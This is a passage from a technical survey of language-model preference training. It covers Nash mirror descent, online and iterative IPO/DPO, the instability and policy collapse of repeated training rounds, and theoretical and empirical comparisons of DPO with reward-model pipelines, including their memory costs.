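| Second | 34.8% | y1 over y3 | Indifferent |
| Third | 34.8% | y3 over y2 | Indifferent |

With uniform sampling, a Bradley–Terry model gives y1 a slightly higher reward than the others, so a policy that only maximises reward always answers y1. If the first group became slightly larger than the other two, the policy would switch to always answering y2. The equilibrium without a KL penalty gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.348, 0.348 and 0.303, which change gradually with the group sizes.

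A KL penalty makes the contrast smaller. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the reward-model pipeline would give y1 a probability of about 0.44, because the reward gaps are small. Randomising gives different users different answers, which is more acceptable for matters of taste than for matters of fact.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the game needs a better model of preferences than a reward model. Their preference model takes both responses as input and predicts which one a rater would choose, so it can represent a cycle. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, its predictions don't depend on which responses were compared, whereas a reward model's scores do when Bradley–Terry fails.

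### Reaching the equilibrium

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which a policy repeatedly improves against its current self. When preferences form a cycle, the policy may keep circling the equilibrium. For many such methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and keeping every past version of a language model takes a lot of storage.

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent. At each step it first forms an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy:

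π'(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−w)·πref(y)^w.

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. The policy then moves from this mixture towards responses that beat the mixture. With a shrinking step size, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes that every response has its own parameter and that the algorithm has access to the exact win rates.

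The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, samples one response from the policy and one from the mixture, and uses the preference model's prediction as a reward. In a summarisation test with PaLM 2 as the judge, Nash-MD-PG with w = 0.125 beat self-play in 59% of comparisons. Training against the fixed starting model gave a policy that beat that model 94% of the time but won only 15% of comparisons with a policy from the reward-model pipeline. The other methods beat the starting model at least 96% of the time, so policies with similar win rates against a weak opponent can still differ greatly. Munos and colleagues present the results as an illustration because they did little tuning.

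### Online IPO

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, reach the same equilibrium from IPO. Their online IPO repeats four steps:

1. Draw two responses, y and y', from the current policy.
2. Ask a preference model for p, the probability that a rater prefers y to y'.
3. Take a gradient step on the IPO loss, weighting the two possible labels by p and 1−p.
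4. Draw the next pair from the updated policy.

Weighting the labels gives each pair a target margin of (2p−1)/(2β), the same as IPO with soft labels. The gradient omits the policy's influence on which responses are sampled.

Online sampling addresses a weakness of offline IPO, whose loss doesn't change when probability moves to responses outside the dataset. If an online policy starts to produce nonsense, the nonsense appears in later pairs, where the preference model can rank it lower. Sampling from the current policy also fixes the regularisation, because IPO's squared penalty on the margin then acts like a true KL penalty. However, the preference model is usually trained on a fixed dataset, so it can be wrong about responses unlike those in that dataset.

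Online IPO settles when the current policy π is the IPO optimum for μ = π, which is also the condition for the equilibrium of the regularised game. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradients of online IPO and self-play in this game have the same direction. The individual updates differ because IPO adjusts the probabilities of both sampled responses, while self-play adjusts only one. Under a condition on the policy and preferences, this makes IPO's updates less noisy.

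This result covers only online IPO and self-play, the special case of Nash-MD-PG with w = 0, although the paper's abstract describes it as an equivalence between IPO and Nash-MD. The optimum of offline IPO still depends on the dataset's μ. Online IPO would stop if it reached the equilibrium, but the two propositions don't show that training gets there.

IPO-MD extends online IPO by drawing both responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies. It has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG with the same mixing weight w. For w above 0, their expected gradients differ because Nash-MD-PG averages over responses from the policy, while IPO-MD averages over responses from the mixture. At the fixed point, the mixture is the equilibrium of the original game with β replaced by β/(1−w), and the trained policy is the best reply to that mixture. Sampling exactly from the mixture is infeasible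 for long responses, so Calandriello and colleagues mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

The result doesn't hold for DPO. With two responses, online IPO and online DPO each settle at the same margin as their offline version, and the IPO and DPO margins are equal only at p = 0.5. Online DPO's optimal margin is therefore still infinite when a preference is certain. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward-model pipeline's optimum is a stationary point of online DPO.

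### Online IPO on summaries

Calandriello and colleagues tested these methods on a summarisation task, using policies with 770 million parameters and a preference model with 3 billion. They trained the preference model on Stiennon's comparisons and the policies on prompts from news articles. They used PaLM 2 to judge the results. The table shows how often online IPO and IPO-MD beat other online methods, averaged over three runs of each method.

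| Opponent | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |

Online IPO won 51.5% of its comparisons with IPO-MD, a lead within the variation between runs. Mixing in the reference policy therefore brought no clear benefit, although it had helped Nash-MD-PG in Munos and colleagues' test. The best β was 1 for online IPO and 5 for online DPO, a ratio close to the one later work found in offline training.

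The online versions of DPO and IPO also did much better than the offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues caution that their setup strongly favours online methods, because the starting model had already learned to write good summaries.

### When repeated rounds fail to settle

Many developers work in rounds instead of changing the opponents at every gradient step. They sample responses from the latest model, collect labels, train a new model and repeat. Chen and colleagues analyse this practice for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. In each round, the new policy is the exact IPO optimum for

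μ = λ·(current policy) + (1−λ)·(fixed policy),

and the reference policy is proportional to (current policy)^α·(original reference)^(1−α). At λ = 1, all the opponents come from the current policy. At α = 0, the reference policy never changes, and at α = 1, each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference.

If λ = 1, α = 0 and β = 0.1, the cycle of a, b and c never settles:

| | a | b | c |
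|---|---|---|---|
| Initial μ | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After one round | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.970 |
| After two rounds | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| After three rounds | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

Each round finds the best reply to the previous round's policy. The uniform policy would stay unchanged, but any small deviation from it grows.

Chen and colleagues give a precise condition for a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a. With uniform starting policies, the equilibrium is unstable if

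α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

For a nearly certain cycle with λ = 1 and α = 0, this happens when β is below about 0.29. If the majorities are only two to one, as with the three raters whose rankings formed a cycle, the threshold is about 0.096. At α = 1, every cycle is unstable if some opponents come from the current policy.

They also prove that the rounds converge to a unique policy, from any starting point, if

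α + λ·‖A‖/(2β) < 1,

where A is the table of preference probabilities minus ½ and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value, a measure of its overall size. For the nearly certain cycle, this guarantees convergence above β ≈ 0.43 when λ = 1 and α = 0. At β = 0.1, it guarantees convergence if the current policy supplies less than about 23% of the opponents. Between the two conditions, neither theorem settles the question.

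The instability comes partly from solving each round completely. If each round moves the log-probabilities only a tenth of the way towards the new optimum, small deviations from the uniform policy shrink, even at β = 0.1 and λ = 1. Online IPO takes small gradient steps, so the instability found here doesn't show that online IPO would oscillate at the same β. The finding applies most directly to developers who train thoroughly between rounds of data collection.

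### When repeated rounds concentrate the policy

If preferences follow a consistent ranking, repeated training can instead concentrate the policy on a single response. Changing the reference policy has a large effect. Suppose there are two responses, the original reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, 80% of raters prefer y1, and β = 1. Each round adds a margin of 0.3 to whatever part of the previous margin the new reference policy keeps:

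| α | Final margin | Final π(y1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 |

At α = 0.9 the final policy is the same as if β were ten times smaller. At α = 1, the KL penalty limits only the distance moved in each round, so the total distance can grow indefinitely. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that at α = 1 the policy ends up always giving the top response, provided preferences are strong enough along the ranking. With more than two responses, sampling more often from the current policy can concentrate it further because good opponents separate good responses more sharply, as in the earlier example.

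Chen and colleagues call this outcome "policy collapse". A developer who refreshes the reference to keep training stable may not realise that doing so removes the long-run limit on how far the policy can move.

They simulated these rounds on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. Each table covers four responses. For each pair of responses, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 tables with a strong, consistent ranking. Larger α and smaller β made policies oscillate more strongly on the cyclic tables and become more concentrated on the ranked ones. Picking attributes at random can itself create cycles, so these counts don't show how common cycles are among real raters. They did not train a language model. They report similar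 behaviour for DPO in an appendix.

### Explaining the gap between online and offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, which examines why online training worked better. The models are now old, but the experiments remain useful because they test several possible causes separately. The team used the IPO loss for both kinds of training, on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters and relabelled the data with it. The offline policy trained directly on these labels, while the online policy trained on the judgements of a smaller preference model that had learned from the same labels. Online training therefore had no extra information about the raters'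 preferences.

Online training nevertheless reached a higher peak win rate on every dataset and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Both online and offline training eventually over-optimised. The team used one setting for the online runs and combined results from many settings for the offline runs, so tuning did not bias the comparison in favour of online training.

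Tang and colleagues first tested whether the online policy did better simply because it saw a wider range of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This brought little improvement except on the chat dataset, where it nearly closed the gap. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so on the other datasets the order of the data mattered. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests the pairs need to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself.

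Next, they tested whether the offline responses were too poor. They generated new pairs from the final online policies, which had high win rates, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Tang and colleagues see a conflict with theory, which they read as predicting that the trained policy should improve on μ, the policy that produced the data. But IPO reweights πref rather than μ. Its optimum is guaranteed to win at least half its comparisons with μ only if μ is no further from πref than the optimum is. Even in theory, therefore, training on data from a much better but distant μ can produce a policy worse than μ.

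They then considered whether the online policy benefited from a more accurate judge. The smaller preference model predicted preferences better than the offline policy's implicit reward did. However, among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to response quality. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly and still wrote better responses.

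The gap also persisted with larger policies and with losses that did not contrast two responses. The most reliable way to improve offline training was to use responses similar to those of the starting model. This resembles early online training, before the policy has changed much. None of these tests rules out a combination of causes, and Tang and colleagues note that they did not use the strongest models of the time.

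### Online and iterative DPO since 2025

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect several rounds to help. It compares how much data offline and on-policy DPO need to reduce their error to ε. Both need enough initial data to make learning possible, and that amount depends on how well the starting policy covers good responses. Offline DPO then needs this amount multiplied by 1/ε², whereas on-policy DPO needs about log(1/ε) rounds. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these factors are 10,000 and about 5. The advantage depends on getting new labels for each round's responses. A preference model trained once on old comparisons can label any number of pairs, but it adds no new information about what raters prefer.

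Chen and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which iterative methods outperformed purely offline training. Other recent results suggest that the responses need not come from the latest policy. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with online DPO and found that sampling from a moving average of its recent weights gave better results on all five benchmarks than sampling from the current model. They suggest that purely on-policy training overfits to recent changes. This fits Tang's finding that slightly out-of-date pairs do no harm. Sampling from the average also keeps the data close to the policy without letting every update immediately change the opponents.

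## How do direct methods compare with a reward-model pipeline?

DPO and the reward-model pipeline have the same optimum when both can represent any reward and any policy. Real models can't, so either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward or the policy is harder to learn. In most experiments since 2024 the pipeline has performed better, mainly because it trains on responses generated during training. DPO needs less memory and doesn't have to generate text during training.

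### Which of the two models is too weak?

Shi and colleagues compare the methods under ideal conditions, where preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are unlimited, and each method finds its exact optimum. They judge each policy by its value, which is its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. A reward model is adequate if it can represent the true reward, and a policy model is adequate if it can represent the best KL-regularised policy.

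| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model adequate | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy model too weak | Pipeline at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy, the pipeline learns the true reward and then picks the available policy with the highest value. DPO instead picks the available policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest value. If the policy model can represent the optimal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO can still reach the optimal policy, while the pipeline optimises the wrong reward.

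One of the paper's constructions shows both cases. In it, responses A and B each have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. The policy model is limited so that C's logit is always halfway between those of A and B.

| Method | A | B | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, limited policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Pipeline, limited policy | 0.99995 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00005 | 0.89 |
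| Best policy without the limit | 0.49999 | 0.49999 | 0.00002 | 0.96 |

Raters prefer A to C as often as they prefer B to C, but under this limit, raising A relative to C lowers B relative to C by the same amount. These effects cancel, so DPO stays at the uniform policy, whatever the size of the rewards or of β. The pipeline's reward model scores A and B equally, so its policy can lower B's probability and almost always answer A, or equally well do the reverse. This happens only when β is small enough, because a strong KL penalty also keeps the pipeline's policy close to uniform.

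The same limit can instead apply to the reward model, so that the reward of C must lie halfway between those of A and B, while the policy can take any form. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three responses, so the pipeline returns the uniform policy, which has a value of 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

### Does online sampling close the gap?

When both models are adequate, new comparisons can bring DPO's training closer to the pipeline's. DPO matches preference probabilities rather than rewards, and the sigmoid is nearly flat where reward gaps are large, so DPO's gradient is weak there. A sampling scheme called PILAF compensates by drawing pairs with large gaps more often. Relative to the policy's own probabilities, it draws a pair with an implicit reward gap of 4 about 14 times as often as a pair with no gap. Shi and colleagues prove that with this sampling the online DPO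 loss approximates the KL-regularised objective, but that the approximation can become poor when the true rewards are large or the policy fits them badly.

Even this sampler may not help when the policy model is too weak. In a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1 and a cap on the margin between A and B, online DPO with PILAF still returns the uniform policy. The limit on the policy causes the conflict between A and B, so changing how often raters see each pair doesn't remove it.

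If the reward model and the policy are both too weak, the outcome depends on how their limits compare. When the reward model can express exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, the pipeline and offline DPO learn the same reward and return the same policy. Online DPO can then do better than both. For example, suppose A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1, the reward model and the policy have the same halfway limit, and the margin between A and B cannot exceed 4.

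| Method | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO and pipeline | 0.592 | 0.130 | 0.278 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 21.0 |

Putting A far above B also wrongly puts C above B. In the offline data, B and C are compared as often as any other pair, so this error limits the margin between A and B. An online policy soon produces B so rarely that the comparison between B and C carries little weight. The pipeline's reward model lacks this advantage because it learned from the same fixed comparisons as offline DPO.

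In the remaining cases, one model can express everything the other can and more, but the more flexible model doesn't always produce the better policy. If the reward model in the first example can represent only the function that gives A 0.1, B −0.1 and C 0, the pipeline favours A and its policy has a value of 0.73, even though the function is wrong about B. DPO can represent the same function, but it learns equal rewards because they fit the comparisons better, and its policy has a value of 0.67.

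Shi and colleagues conclude from these cases that the better policy comes from the better reward, whether explicit or implicit. A "better" reward here has to mean one that leads to a better policy, not one that predicts raters' choices more accurately. The proofs also establish little about the size of the differences. In the example where a more flexible reward model hurts the pipeline, the loss is about 0.000005 on a value of 0.89.

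### How many comparisons does each method need?

The pipeline may need fewer comparisons even if both models are adequate. A reward model scores a response once it is complete, but a language model generates one token at a time, so each token's probability has to reflect how the rest of the response is likely to turn out.

For example, suppose a response has two tokens and only the second affects the reward, earning 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The reference policy follows the first token X with a good second token 90% of the time, and Y with a good one 10% of the time. A reward model can ignore the first token entirely. The best policy cannot, since starting with X makes a good ending more likely. At β = 1, it multiplies the odds of X against Y by

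(0.9·e + 0.1)/(0.1·e + 0.9) = 2.17,

and at β = 0.1 by almost 9. DPO has to learn this factor for every possible first token. The factor depends on the reference policy as well as on the reward, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

The paper's theorem about sparse rewards builds on this. Its task also has two-token responses, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. Both methods are given the correct weights for the second token and have to estimate the rest. The hundredfold difference mentioned earlier (d/n against k·log d/n, for d = 10,000 and k = 10) is in the squared error of the predicted reward gaps after n comparisons.

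The result behind this ratio applies only under narrow conditions. Shi and colleagues say that it does not directly extend to responses of three or more tokens. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², which here means 100 million comparisons, over a thousand times as many as in Stiennon's dataset. The reward model achieves its low error only with an estimator that directly limits the number of non-zero weights, which generally requires searching through combinations of features.

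A practical estimator, which penalises the total size of the weights, has a guarantee of order √(k·log d/n). With 100 million comparisons, that is about 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for DPO. So the theorem does not prove any advantage for an easily trained reward model in the range where the lower bound for DPO holds.

Real rewards may not be sparse enough for a large advantage either. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With d = 10,000, d/(k·log d) would then be only 1.4 to 2.6. The argument about token-by-token choices does not depend on sparsity, but the theorem does not measure how much of a disadvantage those choices create in general.

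### Small experiments with known limits

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using prompts and comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. They treated an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward so they could measure how well each policy did. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

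The pipeline did better than DPO when it had the true reward and a restricted policy. DPO did better when the reward model was restricted and the policy was not. DPO also did better when both were restricted, which the team attributes to the pipeline's especially weak reward model. In another test, with both models unrestricted, the team multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4. The pipeline's lead over online DPO was clearest at the largest scale, as the theory of the PILAF sampler predicts.

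These results confirm that the theory can describe real networks, but they don't show which case a typical developer is in. No ordinary developer has the advantage of knowing the true reward, and few would handicap a reward model by freezing most of it.

In a separate, more realistic test of data efficiency, the team trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the same starting point on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As the data became scarcer, the explicit reward model predicted preferences better than the DPO model, for labels of both which response was better and which was safer.

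### Why can a second stage help without new information?

The pipeline trains its reward model on the same comparisons that DPO could use directly. This step can lose information about raters, and none is added by training the reward model or by using it to label new responses sampled from the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why the pipeline still tends to do better.

To find out, the team ran a closely matched comparison of offline and online DPO on Stiennon's summaries with Pythia models. Both methods used the DPO loss, so any difference could not come from PPO. For the offline method, the team ran DPO on the original comparisons. For the online method, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, drew 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, and made a new preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The settings were the same for both, and the team had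 tuned offline DPO until it scored well above previously published results.

With GPT-4o as the judge, online training that started from the supervised fine-tuned model still beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points over a range of dataset sizes, without any new human labels. One round of online training on top of the offline DPO policy also raised that policy's win rate, while a second pass through the original comparisons did not produce the same gain. The online round also improved the regularised likelihood objective that the paper uses to describe both methods, so the improvement did not appear only in GPT-4o's judgements.

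The team then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additional pairs make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts in online training | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all original pairs from the starting model | Another online round still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalise better | Compare reward models trained on the same data | Explicit ones were more accurate, even on familiar data |

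The second test also weakens the case for online training a little. When the original pairs came from the starting model, one online round from that model roughly matched offline DPO. Online training did better only when it continued from the DPO policy. Offline data that resemble the policy's own responses can therefore close part of the gap between offline and online training, as Tang's earlier experiments also suggested.

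### The generation–verification explanation

The paper's preferred explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that a path should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, training a reward model will tend to find a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that are optimal for a simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but correspond to no simple reward. On this view, reinforcement learning adds no information about the raters, but it uses computation to narrow the search.

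Some of the evidence is indirect. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good as full-sized ones at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The paper also makes a falsifiable prediction that online training should stop helping when generating an output is no harder than checking it.

The team tested this in two ways. The first test limited summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, and the online round then improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. The second replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The online round did not help in this test, but another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy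 could still improve.

Both results fit the explanation, but the ROUGE-L result also has a simpler one. A reward model without access to the reference may predict the score too poorly to guide any policy. That would still support the broader point that the pipeline depends on a reward that is easy to learn, but it would not show that generation and verification matter in themselves.

The explanation also implies that the pipeline's advantage should disappear with enough comparisons and be larger for tasks that require long-range planning, such as multi-turn conversations or sequences of actions by an agent. The summarisation experiments test neither implication. The gap stayed about the same as the team added data, which the paper attributes to the dataset still being far too small to determine the policy directly.

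### Why language models make poor implicit reward models

In several experiments, DPO's implicit reward ranked unseen responses less accurately than an explicit reward model did. This is odd because the two can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss, differing only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward uses the probabilities of the individual tokens.

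Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that an implicit reward model doesn't have to generate correct answers to recognise them. This weakens one possible explanation for its poor performance, that it must also act as a generator and generating may be harder than checking. A policy can give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ above every wrong one while multiplying the correct answers' total probability by at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy gives correct answers a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, the new policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still produce a correct one only about twice in 10¹⁶ attempts.

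They confirmed this with a hard problem: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Pythia-1B, trained on correct and incorrect routes, ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly with its implicit reward, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. Yet the model with the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

This is strong evidence against one part of the generation–verification argument, the claim that the implicit reward is less accurate because generation is difficult. It doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning finds better policies by searching a smaller set. The experiment also suggests that ranking accuracy is an unreliable way to judge DPO, since a nearly perfect ranker was useless as a generator.

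### Dependence on particular words

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. Suppose a model learns to prefer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only its output layer. The logit of "Yes" rises and that of "No" falls, while all other logits stay the same. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore change by the same amount, and the model learns nothing about which is better. An explicit reward model can do better because its internal representation of "Sure" is likely to resemble that of "Yes".

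With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than fail to generalise. Training on a preferred response can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase, an effect closely related to likelihood displacement. The paper explains this by deriving how one training step on a preferred response changes the reward of another response. For the explicit model, the change depends on how similar the representations of the two whole responses are. For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, and different tokens that would fit the same place can contribute negatively.

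A simple experiment produced an extreme case. The team trained four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases:

| Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases | 100% | About 2% |

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. The implicit reward was fitted so closely to the original wording that it ranked almost every paraphrased pair the wrong way round.

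The training data contained only eight different responses, which made their wording unusually easy to memorise, so the team also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward models were usually more accurate, both on UltraFeedback's test set and when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, in which these models had not specialised. Implicit rewards are therefore weaker when the wording changes, but not on every kind of unfamiliar data.

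The explicit reward models also separated good and bad responses by larger margins, after correcting for scale. Earlier work had found that larger margins help reinforcement learning. An accurate explicit reward is especially useful for labelling new responses. In the Pythia experiments, selecting among a DPO model's responses with its own implicit reward improved results somewhat, but an external reward model selected better responses.

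### Earlier head-to-head experiments

Two comparisons from 2024, both using models that are now old, did much to change the early view that DPO matches or beats PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) compared the methods on safety and programming tasks with Llama models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues) used Tülu 2 models. According to Shi and colleagues, the first found that PPO beat DPO when the reward signal was perfect, and the second found that it could do so when the reward model was good.

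Xu and colleagues found that PPO consistently beat DPO on their benchmarks, partly because they normalised the estimated advantage of each action, used large batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. However, moving the reference relaxes the long-run KL constraint, so their PPO differs from ordinary DPO in its constraint as well as its algorithm. They also found that DPO could settle on biased policies that exploit responses outside the data, and suggested iterative DPO as a better alternative.

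Shi and colleagues cite Rafailov's original film-review experiment as an example of the opposite case, in which DPO did better because the pipeline's reward model was weak. A weak reward model can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO trained directly on the true reward.

Differences in data can distort a comparison as much as differences in tuning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred responses affects DPO's results most, while the quality of the rejected ones matters less. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a carefully selected mixture of public preference data beat larger individual datasets under the same DPO training. So if a reward-model pipeline generates its own responses and DPO uses a public dataset, a difference in their results may come from the responses rather than the algorithm.

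Online training makes it hard to compare the methods on equal data. In the Pythia comparison, the preferred response was the best of 25 summaries, which may often have been better than the preferred summary in the original pair. Choosing good examples is part of a reward model's purpose, so it would be wrong to remove this advantage altogether. But a developer could also use a reward model to select better pairs once and then train offline. The fairest test would compare the full pipeline with both that option and DPO on the original data.

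The matched Pythia comparison is better evidence than a comparison of PPO and DPO trained on different data, but it covers only one main task and small models. Shi and colleagues also say they could run only small-scale experiments. These results explain how the pipeline can do better, but they do not reliably estimate its advantage for a current large model.

### What does each method cost?

Policy training with PPO usually uses four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network, which estimates how well an unfinished response will turn out. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer reinforcement-learning method, has no value network. Instead, it samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with a baseline such as the group's average. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and SimPO needs only the policy (*Alignment Tuning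 for Large Language Models*, 2026).

A model in training takes up far more memory than a frozen one, so the number of models is a poor guide to memory use. The memory figures in the table are calculated assuming that every model has 8 billion parameters. They include 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training (for weights, gradients and the Adam optimiser's state) and 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen model. They exclude the memory needed to process and generate text.

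| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory | Generates text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model | 288 GB | Yes |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB | Yes |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB | Yes |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB | No |
| SimPO | Policy | None | 128 GB | No |

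By this estimate, PPO takes twice as much memory as DPO, but GRPO takes only about 11% more. Storing the reference log-probabilities in advance brings DPO down to 128 GB, the same as SimPO. A smaller reward model would reduce the pipeline's total a little. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for its largest policy, which had 175 billion.

Generating text is therefore the more important difference between GRPO and offline DPO. In the Pythia experiments, each online pair required generating and scoring 25 summaries, whereas offline DPO used a stored pair. Generation also takes longer per token than training on existing text, because the model produces tokens one after another. A developer can reduce this time by generating large batches between rounds of training, but the model then trains on slightly outdated responses.

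The pipeline also has to train a reward model first, though this is a single, relatively simple stage. The developer can then use the reward model to score new responses, filter data and compare later versions of the policy. DPO's implicit reward can in principle do the same, but it seems less reliable when the wording changes.

The cost of tuning is harder to estimate. DPO has fewer settings than PPO, which adds some for the value network, the sampling and the size of each update. Offline DPO runs also take little enough compute to repeat with several values of β and the learning rate. But a careful developer still has to generate and judge some responses to decide when to stop DPO. Offline DPO is cheapest for someone who already has suitable comparisons. For someone who would otherwise have to collect a large new dataset from human raters, it may be better to spend the budget on more generation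 and a reward model.

### Where do developers use direct methods?

DPO has become a standard choice in open research because it takes little compute and public preference datasets are available. In late 2025, *When Data is the Algorithm* called it the most widely adopted method for training on preferences, citing its simplicity and efficiency. The 2026 overview of alignment methods treats DPO and its variants as one of the main families, alongside PPO and GRPO.

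In early 2025, however, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* observed that developers of the most capable models almost always used a reward model and online reinforcement learning. It also observed that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 relied on reinforcement learning with their own responses. The two descriptions are compatible, since a method can be common among people who adapt open models and play a smaller part in the largest training runs. But neither paper counts how many developers use each method, and newer models have since overtaken those the second paper describes.

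For reasoning tasks where a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, a developer can reward correct responses without collecting preferences or training a reward model. Preference comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness. A developer can therefore use DPO for these qualities in one stage of training and reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers in another.
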